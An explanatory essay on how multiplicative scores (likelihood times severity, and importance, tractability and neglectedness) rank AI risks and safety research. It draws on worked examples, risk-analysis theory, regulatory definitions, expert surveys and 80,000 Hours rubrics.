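# Multiplicative scores for ranking AI risks and policies: how they fail and how to check them

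## What a multiplicative score estimates and where AI priorities rely on one

A multiplicative score is the product of several ratings, called factors, and people use it to rank items. A company may rate each of its risks from 1 to 5 for how likely it is and from 1 to 5 for how bad it would be, multiply the two, and deal first with the risks that score near 25. A foundation choosing among causes may rate each one for importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) and fund the causes with the highest product. People who set priorities for artificial intelligence use the first kind of score to rank the harms that AI might do and the second to rank the research and policies that might prevent them.

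The product estimates a quantity that nobody can observe directly. For risks, that quantity is usually expected loss. For causes, it is marginal value, the good that one more unit of money or labour would do given what others already spend. A score is good to the extent that it approximates that quantity, or at least ranks the items in the same order.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

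expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool that sorts incoming patients by urgency. In a given year there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, a 9% chance of a minor fault that costs €1 million and a 1% chance of a failure that costs €100 million. The expected loss is 0.09 × €1 million + 0.01 × €100 million, or €1.09 million a year, and nearly all of it comes from the €100 million failure.

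A rater who scores the triage tool's risk has to give it one likelihood and one severity. The likelihood that something goes wrong is 10%, but the severity depends on which failure the rater pictures. A rater who pictures the typical fault will say €1 million, and the product, €0.1 million, is less than a tenth of the true expected loss. A rater who pictures the worst failure will say €100 million, and the product, €10 million, is about nine times the true expected loss. A second risk is a 20% chance of a billing error that costs €2 million. The error either happens at that cost or doesn't happen, so likelihood times severity gives its expected loss exactly, €0.4 million. The rater who pictures typical faults will therefore rank the billing error above the triage tool, although the triage tool's expected loss is more than twice as large.

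Multiplying does give the expected harm if the severity rating is the average harm across all the ways things go wrong, weighted by their chances. For the triage tool that average is €10.9 million, and 10% of it is €1.09 million. But a rater who can work out the €10.9 million has already added up the weighted harms, so the multiplication adds nothing.

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, multiplies probability by damage to get the expected loss of a single scenario, in euros per year. For the general case, it turns to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a table in which each row lists a scenario, its probability and its damage. Kaplan and Garrick define the risk as the whole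 table.

Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever their products match. With many scenarios, the sum of the products is only the mean of what they named the risk curve, which gives, for every level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. For the triage tool, the curve gives a 10% probability of €1 million or more and a 1% probability of €100 million or more. They treated the curve as the risk and the mean as a summary of it. They also argued that the analyst, who is unsure of the probabilities, needs a family of curves to express that uncertainty. Damage can also come in kinds, such as lives and property, that do not fit on one axis. Sixteen years later Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, still held that no number, curve or vector is "big" enough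 to capture the idea. He also recalled that a Society for Risk Analysis committee set up to define "risk" worked for four years, gave up, and asked each author to explain their own usage.

A ranking needs a single order, which a family of curves does not give. Ranking by the mean makes sense for anyone who minds the hundredth million of losses as much as the first. It suits a government insuring thousands of hospitals better than a single hospital, which might survive a hundred small faults but go bankrupt after one large failure. For harms that nobody recovers from, ranking by the mean needs justification.

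Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection now common in discussions of AI risk, that the worst scenario is the one missing from the list. They added a row called "other" with its own probability, so that people argue over a number and the evidence for it. A single likelihood rating has no such row, so a reader cannot tell whether the rater included unforeseen scenarios.

### Ordinal, ratio and logarithmic scales

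Most raters pick a word or a number from 1 to 5 rather than writing down euros and percentages. The effect of multiplying these numbers depends on the kind of scale they come from.

An ordinal scale gives the order of items but not the distances between them. Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, as do the numbers 1, 2 and 3 when they stand for those words. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes the results of qualitative risk assessment in similar terms, as adjectives such as "small" or comparisons between one risk and another. Because only the order of the codes carries information, 1, 2 and 5 would represent low, medium and high as faithfully as 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one risk has low likelihood and high severity, and another is medium on both. Under the codes 1, 2 and 3, their products are 3 and 4, so the second risk ranks first. Under 1, 2 and 5, the products are 5 and 4, so the first risk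 ranks first. This is called rank reversal, a change in the order of two items that comes from the scoring method and not from any fact about the items.

A ratio scale, such as deaths, dollars or probability, has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one amount is twice another. Only the unit is arbitrary, and switching from dollars to euros multiplies every score by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking.

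On a logarithmic scale, such as the Richter scale for earthquakes, each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. If each step in likelihood or severity means a tenfold increase, adding the two scores corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities, just as 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. Multiplying the scores instead can rank risks in the wrong order. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 is ten times as large as a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3, since the sums are 6 and 5, but the products are 5 and 6, so multiplication ranks the smaller risk higher. This mistake is easy to make because a 1-to-5 rating form often looks the same whichever scale its designer had in mind.

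### When a product is the right number

Four conditions have to hold for a product of ratings to equal the quantity it stands for.

1. The factors are on ratio scales. (Logarithmic scores with a common step will also do, provided that someone adds them.)

2. Each factor is an estimate given the ones before it. Suppose the chance that a model could help someone build a weapon is 20%, and the chance that somebody uses it that way, if it could, is 30%. The chance of misuse is then 6%. A rater who answers the second question with the overall chance of misuse, 6%, has already allowed for the possibility that the model is no help, and multiplying by 20% again brings the result down to 1.2%. Severity works the same way. It has to be the harm if the event happens.

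3. Averages go into the multiplication only when the uncertain factors do not move together. Say it is a coin toss whether AI systems turn out hard to control. If they do, the chance of a serious accident is 40% and the damage from one would be €100 billion. If they do not, the chance is 2% and the damage €1 billion. The average chance is 21%, the average damage is €50.5 billion, and the product is about €10.6 billion. The actual expected loss is half of €40 billion plus half of €0.02 billion, about €20 billion. In general the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two factors rise and fall together. Here the covariance accounts for almost half of the loss.

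4. The result comes out in the unit that the decision needs. Expected loss in euros per year tells a hospital how large a risk is. A manager with a budget needs to know how much loss each extra euro would avert. If €1 million spent on the triage tool trims its expected loss by 1%, each euro averts about one cent of loss a year. If €100,000 spent on billing halves the expected loss there, each euro averts two euros. The smaller risk is the better purchase by a factor of nearly two hundred.

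A score can break one of these conditions and still rank items well enough. If two risks differ a thousandfold, an error of a factor of two in each doesn't change their order. Errors can change the order when items are close together, as many are on a long list where most ratings are 3 or 4.

### Law, standards, company registers and philanthropy

Legal and official definitions of AI risk include the two factors of expected loss, probability and severity, but don't say to multiply them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but leaves open how to combine them. Compliance doesn't require calculating a score either. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act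 contains rules for classifying systems into levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels and few or none for systems such as spam filters and computer games. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, starts from a tension in this scheme. A combination of probability and severity implies a quantity, but the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgment. Multiplying probability by severity for these risks would first require assigning a number to the violation of a right.

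Many firms follow ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and people usually express risk through sources, events, consequences and likelihood. ISO chose the word "likelihood" over "probability" so that it would cover chances described in general terms as well as mathematical ones. A firm can therefore satisfy the definition with ordinal words like "rare" and "possible". ISO has listed the standard for revision.

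The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a voluntary framework for AI risk. Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), treats risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and recommends giving the highest risks the most urgent attention. Two of the chapter's points are hard to reconcile with a score. First, it says that being unable to measure a risk properly does not make the risk high or low, but a rating form requires a number anyway. Second, it says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until someone can manage them. This rule takes the worst risks out of the ranking, so they no longer compete with the rest for attention.

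Organisations introduce multiplication when they turn such definitions into a working document. A company's risk register is a table with a row for each risk. Its columns commonly hold a likelihood rating, a severity rating, their product and the name of whoever has to deal with the risk. Many companies also plot the ratings on a risk matrix, a coloured grid with faults beyond those of the product.

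Philanthropists use the product for a different purpose, because a donor mostly wants to know what extra money would achieve. Grant-makers and charities in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with a given budget, use ITN to compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and AI safety. Under ITN, a problem deserves more money if it is large, if work on it makes progress, and if few people already work on it. Some users multiply ratings of the three. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has scored problems on logarithmic scales and added the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying and harder to get wrong.

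Scores are much quicker to produce than the curves Kaplan and Garrick had in mind. Those came from work like the Reactor Safety Study, a large American government analysis that compared the chance of deaths from nuclear accidents with that of deaths from air crashes and dam failures. Nobody is going to commission a study like that for every item on a list of a hundred, whereas scoring takes each rater an afternoon. A reader who thinks a likelihood should be 2 instead of 4 can change it and see how the item's rank changes, which is hard to do with an essay. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk wastes scarce resources, and scoring makes raters put some risks above others when they might otherwise call all of them priorities.

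### Two expert studies of AI priorities

Two recent studies apply this kind of reasoning to AI on a large scale, one to rank harms and the other to rank research that might reduce them.

The study of harms, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons in between, and may revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, working in universities, companies, governments and civil society, and 214 finished all three rounds. The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Some experts had nominated themselves through a public form,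 and Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity (negligible, minor, substantial, severe, catastrophic) to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario and once assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This is much better than asking for one likelihood and one severity, because the answers give the risk curve itself, in five steps, and an expert can express a small chance of disaster alongside a large chance of something mild.

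The difficulty returns when the researchers reduce each distribution to a mean on a scale from 1 to 5, because those five levels are ordinal. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" and one who splits them evenly between "negligible" and "catastrophic" both give a mean of 3. The study defines substantial physical harm as fewer than 100 casualties and catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, so the first expert expects fewer than 100 deaths and the second expects over 500,000 on average. The study therefore also reports the probability of the catastrophic level separately, which is much closer to what a reader worried about disasters would want.

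MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a public website for exploring the data, plots the expected severity of the 24 risks against their likelihood of significant harm, under the heading "Severity × Likelihood". Multiplying the two would be a mistake, because expected severity already includes the probabilities and the product would count them twice. This would break the second of the four conditions.

Saeri and colleagues say they ranked perceived danger and did not ask which mitigations work or what they cost. They also cite ISO 31000 as advice to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That rule would be right if each euro reduced every risk by the same proportion, but the hospital example shows how badly it can do otherwise. Comparing the two scenarios comes closer to measuring loss averted, though the second was deliberately described only briefly, and experts may have pictured quite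 different policies.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the corresponding study for research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and independent researchers did most of the work. The survey covered 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, from formal verification to the monitoring of AI agents. The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published in the fields covered, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated the areas within them, giving 546 assessments, an average of just over five per area. The ranking excludes any area with fewer than three ratings on either question. Because the answers were anonymous, the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

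Each area got two ratings, both from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Importance" measured agreement that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic impact). "Tractability" measured agreement that about $10 million of additional funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area's ratings on each scale and multiplied the two averages to get a score they called "promise", which has a maximum of 25.

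They wanted the most risk reduction per marginal dollar, and nobody had published a ranking of this kind for technical safety research. They feared that without one, money would go to the most visible laboratories and to approaches already in fashion. They said they multiplied because an area should do well on both questions to count as a priority. A product does favour balance, since averages of 3 and 3 give 9 while averages of 5 and 1 give 5, although the sums are equal. But favouring balance is a rule about what deserves priority, and whether the product tracks marginal value is a separate question.

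There are reasons to doubt that it does. A rating of 5 for importance means strong agreement that the reduction would be significant, and a rater can agree as strongly about an area that would save a few hundred lives as about one that would prevent a global disaster. The importance rating is also conditional on the core problems being solved and the solutions being used, whereas the tractability rating covers only measurable advances. Nobody rated the chance that such advances would lead to solutions that are used. Neither question mentions how much money an area already receives. The word "additional" may prompt raters to consider it, but ITN makes it a separate factor.

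## Splitting the value of extra work into importance, tractability and neglectedness

ITN includes neglectedness because the effect of an extra dollar usually depends on how much has already been spent. The first few million dollars spent on a disease may pay for the trial of a promising vaccine. After ten billion, another million may buy only a slightly better version of a drug that already works.

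### Deriving the three factors

Let I be the value of solving a problem completely, in dollars, lives or some other unit. Let p(r) be the share of the problem that r dollars would solve, so that p runs from 0 to 1. If the world currently spends R dollars, one more dollar solves a further share p′(R), which is the slope of the curve at R. The value of that dollar is

marginal value = I × p′(R)

This is a complete answer with only two factors. ITN comes from multiplying and dividing by R:

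marginal value = I × [R × p′(R)] × [1/R]

The factor I is importance. The middle bracket is tractability, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. If it equals 0.05, 1% more money solves about 0.05% of the problem. The last factor, 1/R, is neglectedness, because one dollar is a larger proportional increase when spending is low. Since R cancels, the split doesn't change the value of an extra dollar, only the questions people have to answer to estimate it.

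Suppose that scams using cloned voices cost people $2 billion a year, and that banks and police forces spend $10 million a year fighting them. An investigator expects that doubling this spending would prevent 3% of the losses. The return is $2 billion × 0.03 ÷ $10 million, or $6 of losses prevented per extra dollar. Suppose also that ordinary card fraud costs $20 billion a year, that $5 billion a year is spent fighting it, and that doubling this spending would prevent 5% of the losses. The return is $20 billion × 0.05 ÷ $5 billion, or 20 cents per extra dollar. Card fraud is ten times larger and more tractable, but an extra dollar prevents thirty times as much loss when spent on cloned-voice scams.

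The $6 is the average return per dollar over the extra $10 million. If each doubling solves the same additional share of the problem, the first extra dollar returns about $8.70 and the last about $4.30. For problems that all behave like this, the average understates the first dollar's return by the same proportion, so ranking by either gives the same order. With other patterns of returns, the two rankings can differ.

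### The 80,000 Hours rubrics

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, turns the formula into a scoring form. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the original framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The form calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". In the main columns, every two points represent a factor of ten.

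| Points | Scale: healthy years of life saved per year | Scale: cut in the risk of extinction | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1 billion | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 10 million | 0.01% | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
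| 6 | 100,000 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Since the scales are logarithmic, the rater adds the three scores. A problem that destroys 10 million healthy years of life a year (10 points), receives $100 million (6 points) and would shrink by 1% if its funding doubled (4 points) scores 20. Doubling its funding would save 100,000 healthy years for $100 million, or one for every $1,000. For a problem that scores 24, doubling the funding would save one for every $10.

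The rubric has a second column for neglectedness, the number of full-time staff, with 1,000 people worth the same 6 points as $100 million. When money and staff give different scores, the rater should take the lower one, since most of the resources are there. (The guide's own example slips here. It gives a problem with $10 billion of spending 4 points, where the table gives it 2.)

The charity usually assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, because even obscure problems tend to have some group working on them. That caps neglectedness at 10 points unless a thorough search finds less spending. The charity also counts only direct effort, meaning money and people aimed at the problem on purpose. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that trying to include everything that helps by accident had proved impractical. For example, most progress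 against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, which this rule excludes. Leaving that research out does no harm as long as the solvability question is about doubling the same direct spending, because whatever R the rater picks then cancels.

80,000 Hours considers it reasonable to be confident that one problem is better to work on than another if their scores differ by 4 points or more, a factor of at least 100. It considers a gap of 3 points or less a close call. Some of its totals implied 10,000-fold differences between problems, which it did not believe, partly because a very high score is often a sign of a mistake.

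The exchange rates between the scale columns matter more than any of these rules. One row equates a 1% cut in the risk of extinction with a billion healthy years of life every year. A rater who valued the same cut at 10 million would take 4 points off the scale score of every problem that matters mainly because of extinction, and 4 points is the charity's entire margin for confidence. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores rated risks from AI over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, a lead of more than 6 points.

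### What 80,000 Hours publishes now

The charity's list of problems no longer has numerical scores. Arden Koehler, who had the final say on the ranking as the charity's website director, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the estimates behind the scores weren't really determining the charity's views and that the numbers gave a "misleading sense of precision". In the process Koehler described, staff and outside advisers rank the problems in surveys, colleagues argue about the rankings, and one person decides the final order, starting from the previous list. ITN still shapes those judgements, but readers can no longer change a score and see how the order changes.

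The charity 80,000 Hours has put AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) merged the list's separate categories into one ranking and added more problems related to AI. The list now starts with powerful AI systems escaping human control, followed by people using AI to seize power and then pandemics. 80,000 Hours gives AI priority because of the size of the possible harm, the speed at which AI is advancing and how few people work on the risks (fewer than 10,000 worldwide, by its estimate). It now estimates that work on the most pressing problems is 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries.

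The charity says that the order depends on its values and that it is "pretty sure" parts of the order are wrong. Without its views on future generations, transformative AI and uncertain bets, it says, AI would stand out less and factory farming and global health would move up. AI would plausibly still rank first for someone who cares only about people alive today but expects human-level AI by 2030. Using the list to compare AI with other problems also calls for caution because the charity decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AI. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, so its assessments of them are becoming outdated.

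### Counting neglectedness twice

When people rate the factors by their everyday meanings, a single fact can raise all three. A problem that hardly anyone works on scores well on neglectedness. It also scores well on importance, because it is still serious when nobody has dealt with it, and it looks tractable because nobody has tried the easy approaches. On the 80,000 Hours scales, a tenfold difference in spending should be worth 2 points. A rater who adds an extra point each for importance and tractability makes it worth 4, which represents a hundredfold advantage.

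The usual remedy is to rate each factor while holding the others fixed. For example, the rater judges how tractable each problem is compared with equally neglected problems.

Work already done can inflate a score in a similar way. Suppose a disease once took 10 million healthy years of life a year and vaccination has removed 90% of that. If doubling the budget would eliminate a fifth of what remains, it would save 200,000 years. A rater who enters the original 10 million as the scale and a fifth as the solvability gets 2 million. 80,000 Hours leaves room for this error because it defines solvability in terms of the remaining problem, but its rubric uses the problem as defined under scale. Raters can use either the original or the remaining problem, as long as they use the same one for both factors.

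Some people define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, which is p′(R). Importance times tractability is then already the marginal value, so it should not also be multiplied by neglectedness. The tractability question in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, about an additional $10 million, comes close to this definition. If respondents took an area's existing funding into account, multiplying the survey's "promise" score by a separate neglectedness rating would count that funding twice.

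### Where one problem ends and the next begins

Scoring a problem requires deciding what belongs to it. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. For example, malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is one of the best parts of global health to work on. That ranking isn't wrong, but someone who wants a cause to rank highly can redefine it until it does.

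As an extreme case, suppose it costs the same to help any poor person, and one of them, P, currently gets no aid. If someone treats "helping P" as a separate problem, spending on it is zero, so 1/R is infinite. P's problem then outranks world poverty, even though a dollar does as much good for P as for any other poor person.

The complete formula avoids this. If $1,000 would solve P's problem and each dollar solves an equal share, then tractability at current spending R is R/1,000. Multiplying by 1/R gives 1/1,000 for any R above zero. The infinite score comes from ranking by importance and neglectedness alone, or from giving P's problem the tractability of a typical cause. But the formula fails in another way when R is exactly zero. Any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so the tractability of an untouched problem is undefined. *Against neglectedness* raises this as its first objection.

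Defenders of ITN call this an edge case and point out that price elasticities, which economists use, have the same defect. That seems right for a list of large causes, where spending is never zero. The assumed minimum of $1 million avoids the division by zero but can produce the opposite error, since it would make helping P look a thousand times worse than helping anybody else. This matters little when comparing malaria with AI, but more for long lists of narrow research topics, some of which may well get less than $1 million.

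Broadening a problem can inflate its score too. Suppose a charity that tests medical chatbots for dangerous advice restates its problem as "making sure AI goes well for humanity". The importance rises a thousandfold or more. If few others describe their work that way, the neglectedness barely changes. A common rule of thumb is that most problems differ in tractability by a factor of at most about 100. A rater who follows it divides tractability by no more than 100, so the score rises at least tenfold, even though the charity would spend its next dollar on the same tests.

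Defining the problem differently for different factors has the same effect. People often compare the vast sums going into AI development with the small number of people working on AI safety. If "safety" means preventing every serious harm from AI, the count should include engineers who make commercial systems more reliable. If it means only technical research on catastrophic risks, the importance rating should cover only the part of the danger that such research could remove.

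### How returns diminish

Using 1/R as a guide to value means assuming a particular curve. Three simple curves show how much the estimated value depends on that assumption. Suppose that solving a problem is worth $1 billion, and let k be $100 million.

With logarithmic returns, p(r) grows by a fixed amount each time spending doubles. Then p(r) = a × ln(r/r₀) for some constants a and r₀, and the slope is a/r. Tractability, R × p′(R), equals a at every level of spending, so marginal value is I × a/R, which doubles when R is halved. The formula can't hold down to zero spending or beyond the point where p reaches 1.

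With saturating returns, p(r) = r/(r+k), where k is the amount that would solve half the problem. The slope, k/(r+k)², is highest at r = 0, where it equals 1/k, so the first dollar is worth the most but its value is finite.

With S-shaped returns, p(r) = r²/(r²+k²). As before, r = k solves half the problem, but the slope, 2rk²/(r²+k²)², starts at zero and rises until r is about 0.58k. Early money pays for things that do little by themselves, such as equipment and training.

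The table shows the value of the next dollar. The constant a is 0.25, which makes the logarithmic curve match the saturating one at $100 million.

| Current spending | Logarithmic | Saturating | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | infinite | $10.00 | $0 |
| $1 million | $250.00 | $9.80 | $0.20 |
| $10 million | $25.00 | $8.26 | $1.96 |
| $100 million | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| $1 billion | $0.25 | $0.08 | $0.02 |

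If someone knew only what a dollar achieves at $100 million and used 1/R to estimate what it would achieve at $1 million, they would expect a hundredfold improvement. On the saturating curve the real gain is about fourfold. On the S-shaped curve the dollar does only 1/25 as much good at the lower level, so the 1/R estimate makes the neglected problem look far better than it is. The value of a donation also depends on its size. A donor who put $100 million into an untouched problem would solve half of it on either curve, for an average of $5 of value per dollar. A donor with $10,000 would achieve almost nothing on the S-shaped curve.

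80,000 Hours holds that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. *Against neglectedness* gives several reasons to doubt this. Groundwork may be necessary before people can tell which opportunities are best. Charities may also choose poorly. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, the essay counts four that seem to focus on factory farming, so good opportunities can stay open even in a well-funded field. Returns should also fall more slowly in a huge problem, such as building a system of global governance, than in a small one, such as a single parasitic disease. Finally, a few exceptional people often produce most of the progress, so who joins matters more than how many people already work on the problem. 80,000 Hours does allow for this in its advice to individuals, by adding up to 4 points for personal fit.

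The essay also describes "clustered value" problems, which produce value only when the work is complete. For example, a vaccine that is 90% finished protects nobody. If a field needs a known amount of work to succeed, each hour of that work counts equally, so there is no reason to prefer the problem with fewer people working on it.

But the amount is rarely known, and uncertainty about it makes the expected returns logarithmic again. Suppose a breakthrough needs a total of somewhere between $1 million and $100 billion, and each of the five tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. Then every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, and every doubling adds about 6, whether the field has $10 million or $10 billion. 80,000 Hours scores such cases in a similar way, treating a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal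 to certainly solving 10% of it. The neglectedness factor works for this type of problem, but it works badly when people have good reason to think that success is still far off, because doubling a tiny budget then achieves almost nothing.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* argues more formally that the three factors are an application of the chain rule and therefore hold for any curve, including one with setup costs. This is correct. On the S-shaped curve at $1 million, tractability is 0.02%, and $1 billion × 0.0002 ÷ $1 million gives the right answer of 20 cents. But the result then depends entirely on getting the tractability rating right. A rater would have to give the problem less than 1 point out of 8 for solvability, even though the low spending suggests plenty of easy wins. The paper acknowledges that people rarely know the exact curve in practice, and that the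 uncertain factors may depend on each other, which is a separate problem for any score that multiplies them.

### Estimating the value of a project directly

Donors fund particular projects, and a cause can score badly while containing an excellent one. The reverse also happens: a vast, neglected problem may have no project worth funding. Where somebody can estimate what a specific project would achieve, the size of the surrounding problem and the total spent on it drop out. The cage-free egg campaigns are a case in point. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the charity reports that one campaign cost about $85 million over ten years and has kept around a billion chickens out of cramped cages. That is roughly 12 chickens per dollar, and nobody needs to know how many animals live on factory farms to work it out. (It is an average, though, and the companies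 that were easiest to persuade probably came first.)

Critics of ITN go further and argue that anyone who knows all three factors already knows the value of an extra dollar, since that is their product, and could have estimated it without measuring the size of the problem or the money going into it. They accept ITN as a starting point when nobody has a sense of what the money would do. For a decision with tens of millions of dollars at stake, such as whether to fund work on climate change or global poverty, they want an account of what the money would buy, who would oppose it and how likely it is to work. For AI safety, the corresponding question is whether technical research can make the systems safer at all, which a tractability rating of 3 or 4 does little to answer.

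Splitting the value of extra work into parts helps because the parts can be easier to estimate than the whole. Few people have any idea what $1,000 would do for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It is easier to discuss what would happen if the field had twice as many researchers, and easier still to look up how many it has. A reader who disagrees with the answer can also see which part to dispute. 80,000 Hours adds that direct estimates are very hard for original research, political advocacy and fields with no known interventions, which together cover most work on AI risk.

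Both sides have a point, and they differ less than they seem to. To say what doubling a field would achieve, a rater has to imagine what the new people would do, which amounts to roughly estimating the value of projects. ITN seems most reliable for discarding problems. If a problem is tiny, hopeless, or about to be solved by other people, a rater can drop it after a quick look at one factor and save the slower work of evaluating projects for the problems that remain.

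### How neglected AI safety is

Spending is supposed to be the easy factor to look up, and for AI safety it has changed quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists thirteen philanthropic funders whose giving adds up to about $0.57 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to each other, and the largest item for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, covers all catastrophic risks. Without Coefficient Giving, the totals still grow from about $0.16 billion to $0.85 billion. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

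On the 80,000 Hours scale, an increase in AI safety spending from $0.57 billion to $1.85 billion lowers neglectedness from about 4.5 points to about 3.5. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changes, a dollar given in 2026 does about 30% as much good as one given in 2025. The charity treated differences much larger than one point as close calls, so this drop wouldn't displace AI from the top of the list. It does remove one argument for the ranking, because 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, and by that measure AI safety is no longer clearly the more neglected of the two. Its higher rank now has to rest on importance, tractability or the number of people working on it.

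Counting people instead of money changes the neglectedness score. Fewer than 10,000 people work on AI risks, which earns at least 4 points. The charity's career guide estimates that about 1,000 work on alignment and control, which earns 6. The score therefore ranges from 3.5 to 6, depending on whether a rater counts money or people, and all AI risks or just the problem of control. That 2.5-point gap corresponds to a factor of about 18.

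A narrower definition also lowers the funding estimate. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, put "strict" AI safety funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, well under half of the total from Manifund's list. The post presents a scenario model, explicitly not a forecast. In its base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, mainly because Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation could then sell shares and donate the proceeds. That would be 31 times the 2025 level and would lower the field's neglectedness score by 3 points. But in the model, the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it in 2028, and the full amount only from 2033.

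If something like that happens, 1/R will be a poor guide for donors, because an extra dollar would wait behind other unspent money, but it may still be a good time to take a job in the field. A commenter under *Against neglectedness* suggested treating a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. If returns to those combined resources are logarithmic, then p = a × ln(√F × √L) plus a constant, where F is funding and L is the number of people. This equals (a/2) × ln F + (a/2) × ln L plus the same constant, so the value of another dollar is I × a/(2F) and the value of another person is I × a/(2L). Tripling the funding cuts the value of the next dollar to a third but doesn't change the value of the next person. A list for both donors and job-seekers would therefore need two neglectedness scores for each problem.

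## Choosing the rating scales

On the 80,000 Hours rubric, each point represents a fixed multiple of something measurable, such as dollars spent or years of healthy life lost. Most rating forms instead ask for a number from 1 to 5 that represents a verbal label, such as "moderate", but the people who collect the ratings still multiply them.

### Relabelling the ratings

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard account of what people may do with such numbers. It sorts scales into four types (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio) according to which changes to the numbers preserve their information. An ordinal scale keeps its information under any change that preserves the order, such as replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 5.

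Later theorists turned this into a test. As Marichal (2009) explains in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, a statement about measurements is "meaningful" if it stays true, or stays false, under every acceptable version of the scale. "Paris is twice as warm as Rome" fails the test because it is true at 20 and 10 degrees Celsius but false when the same temperatures are given as 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Comparing averages of ordinal ratings also fails. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, compare the pair of ratings 3 and 5 with the pair 1 and 8. The second pair has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. If 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, while 1 and 8 stay the same, the order of the four ratings is unchanged, but the first pair now has the higher average, 5.5 against 4.5.

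Rankings by product also depend on the numbers assigned to the rating levels. Suppose likelihood and severity each have five ordered levels, which gives 25 combinations and 300 pairs of different combinations. In 200 of these pairs, one combination is at least as high on both ratings, so it has the higher product under any positive numbers that increase with the level. In the other 100, one combination has the higher likelihood and the other has the higher severity, so the chosen numbers determine which comes first. A large enough gap between the numbers for the two likelihood levels puts the first combination ahead, and a large enough gap between those for the two severity levels puts the second ahead.

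Multiplying is right for real quantities, such as accidents per year and euros per accident. These are ratio scales with independent units. Marichal and Mesiar cite a proof that, if the result must also be a ratio scale whatever the units, the only continuous formulas that work for such factors are products of their powers. A ranking based on adding accidents to euros could change when someone switched from euros to cents.

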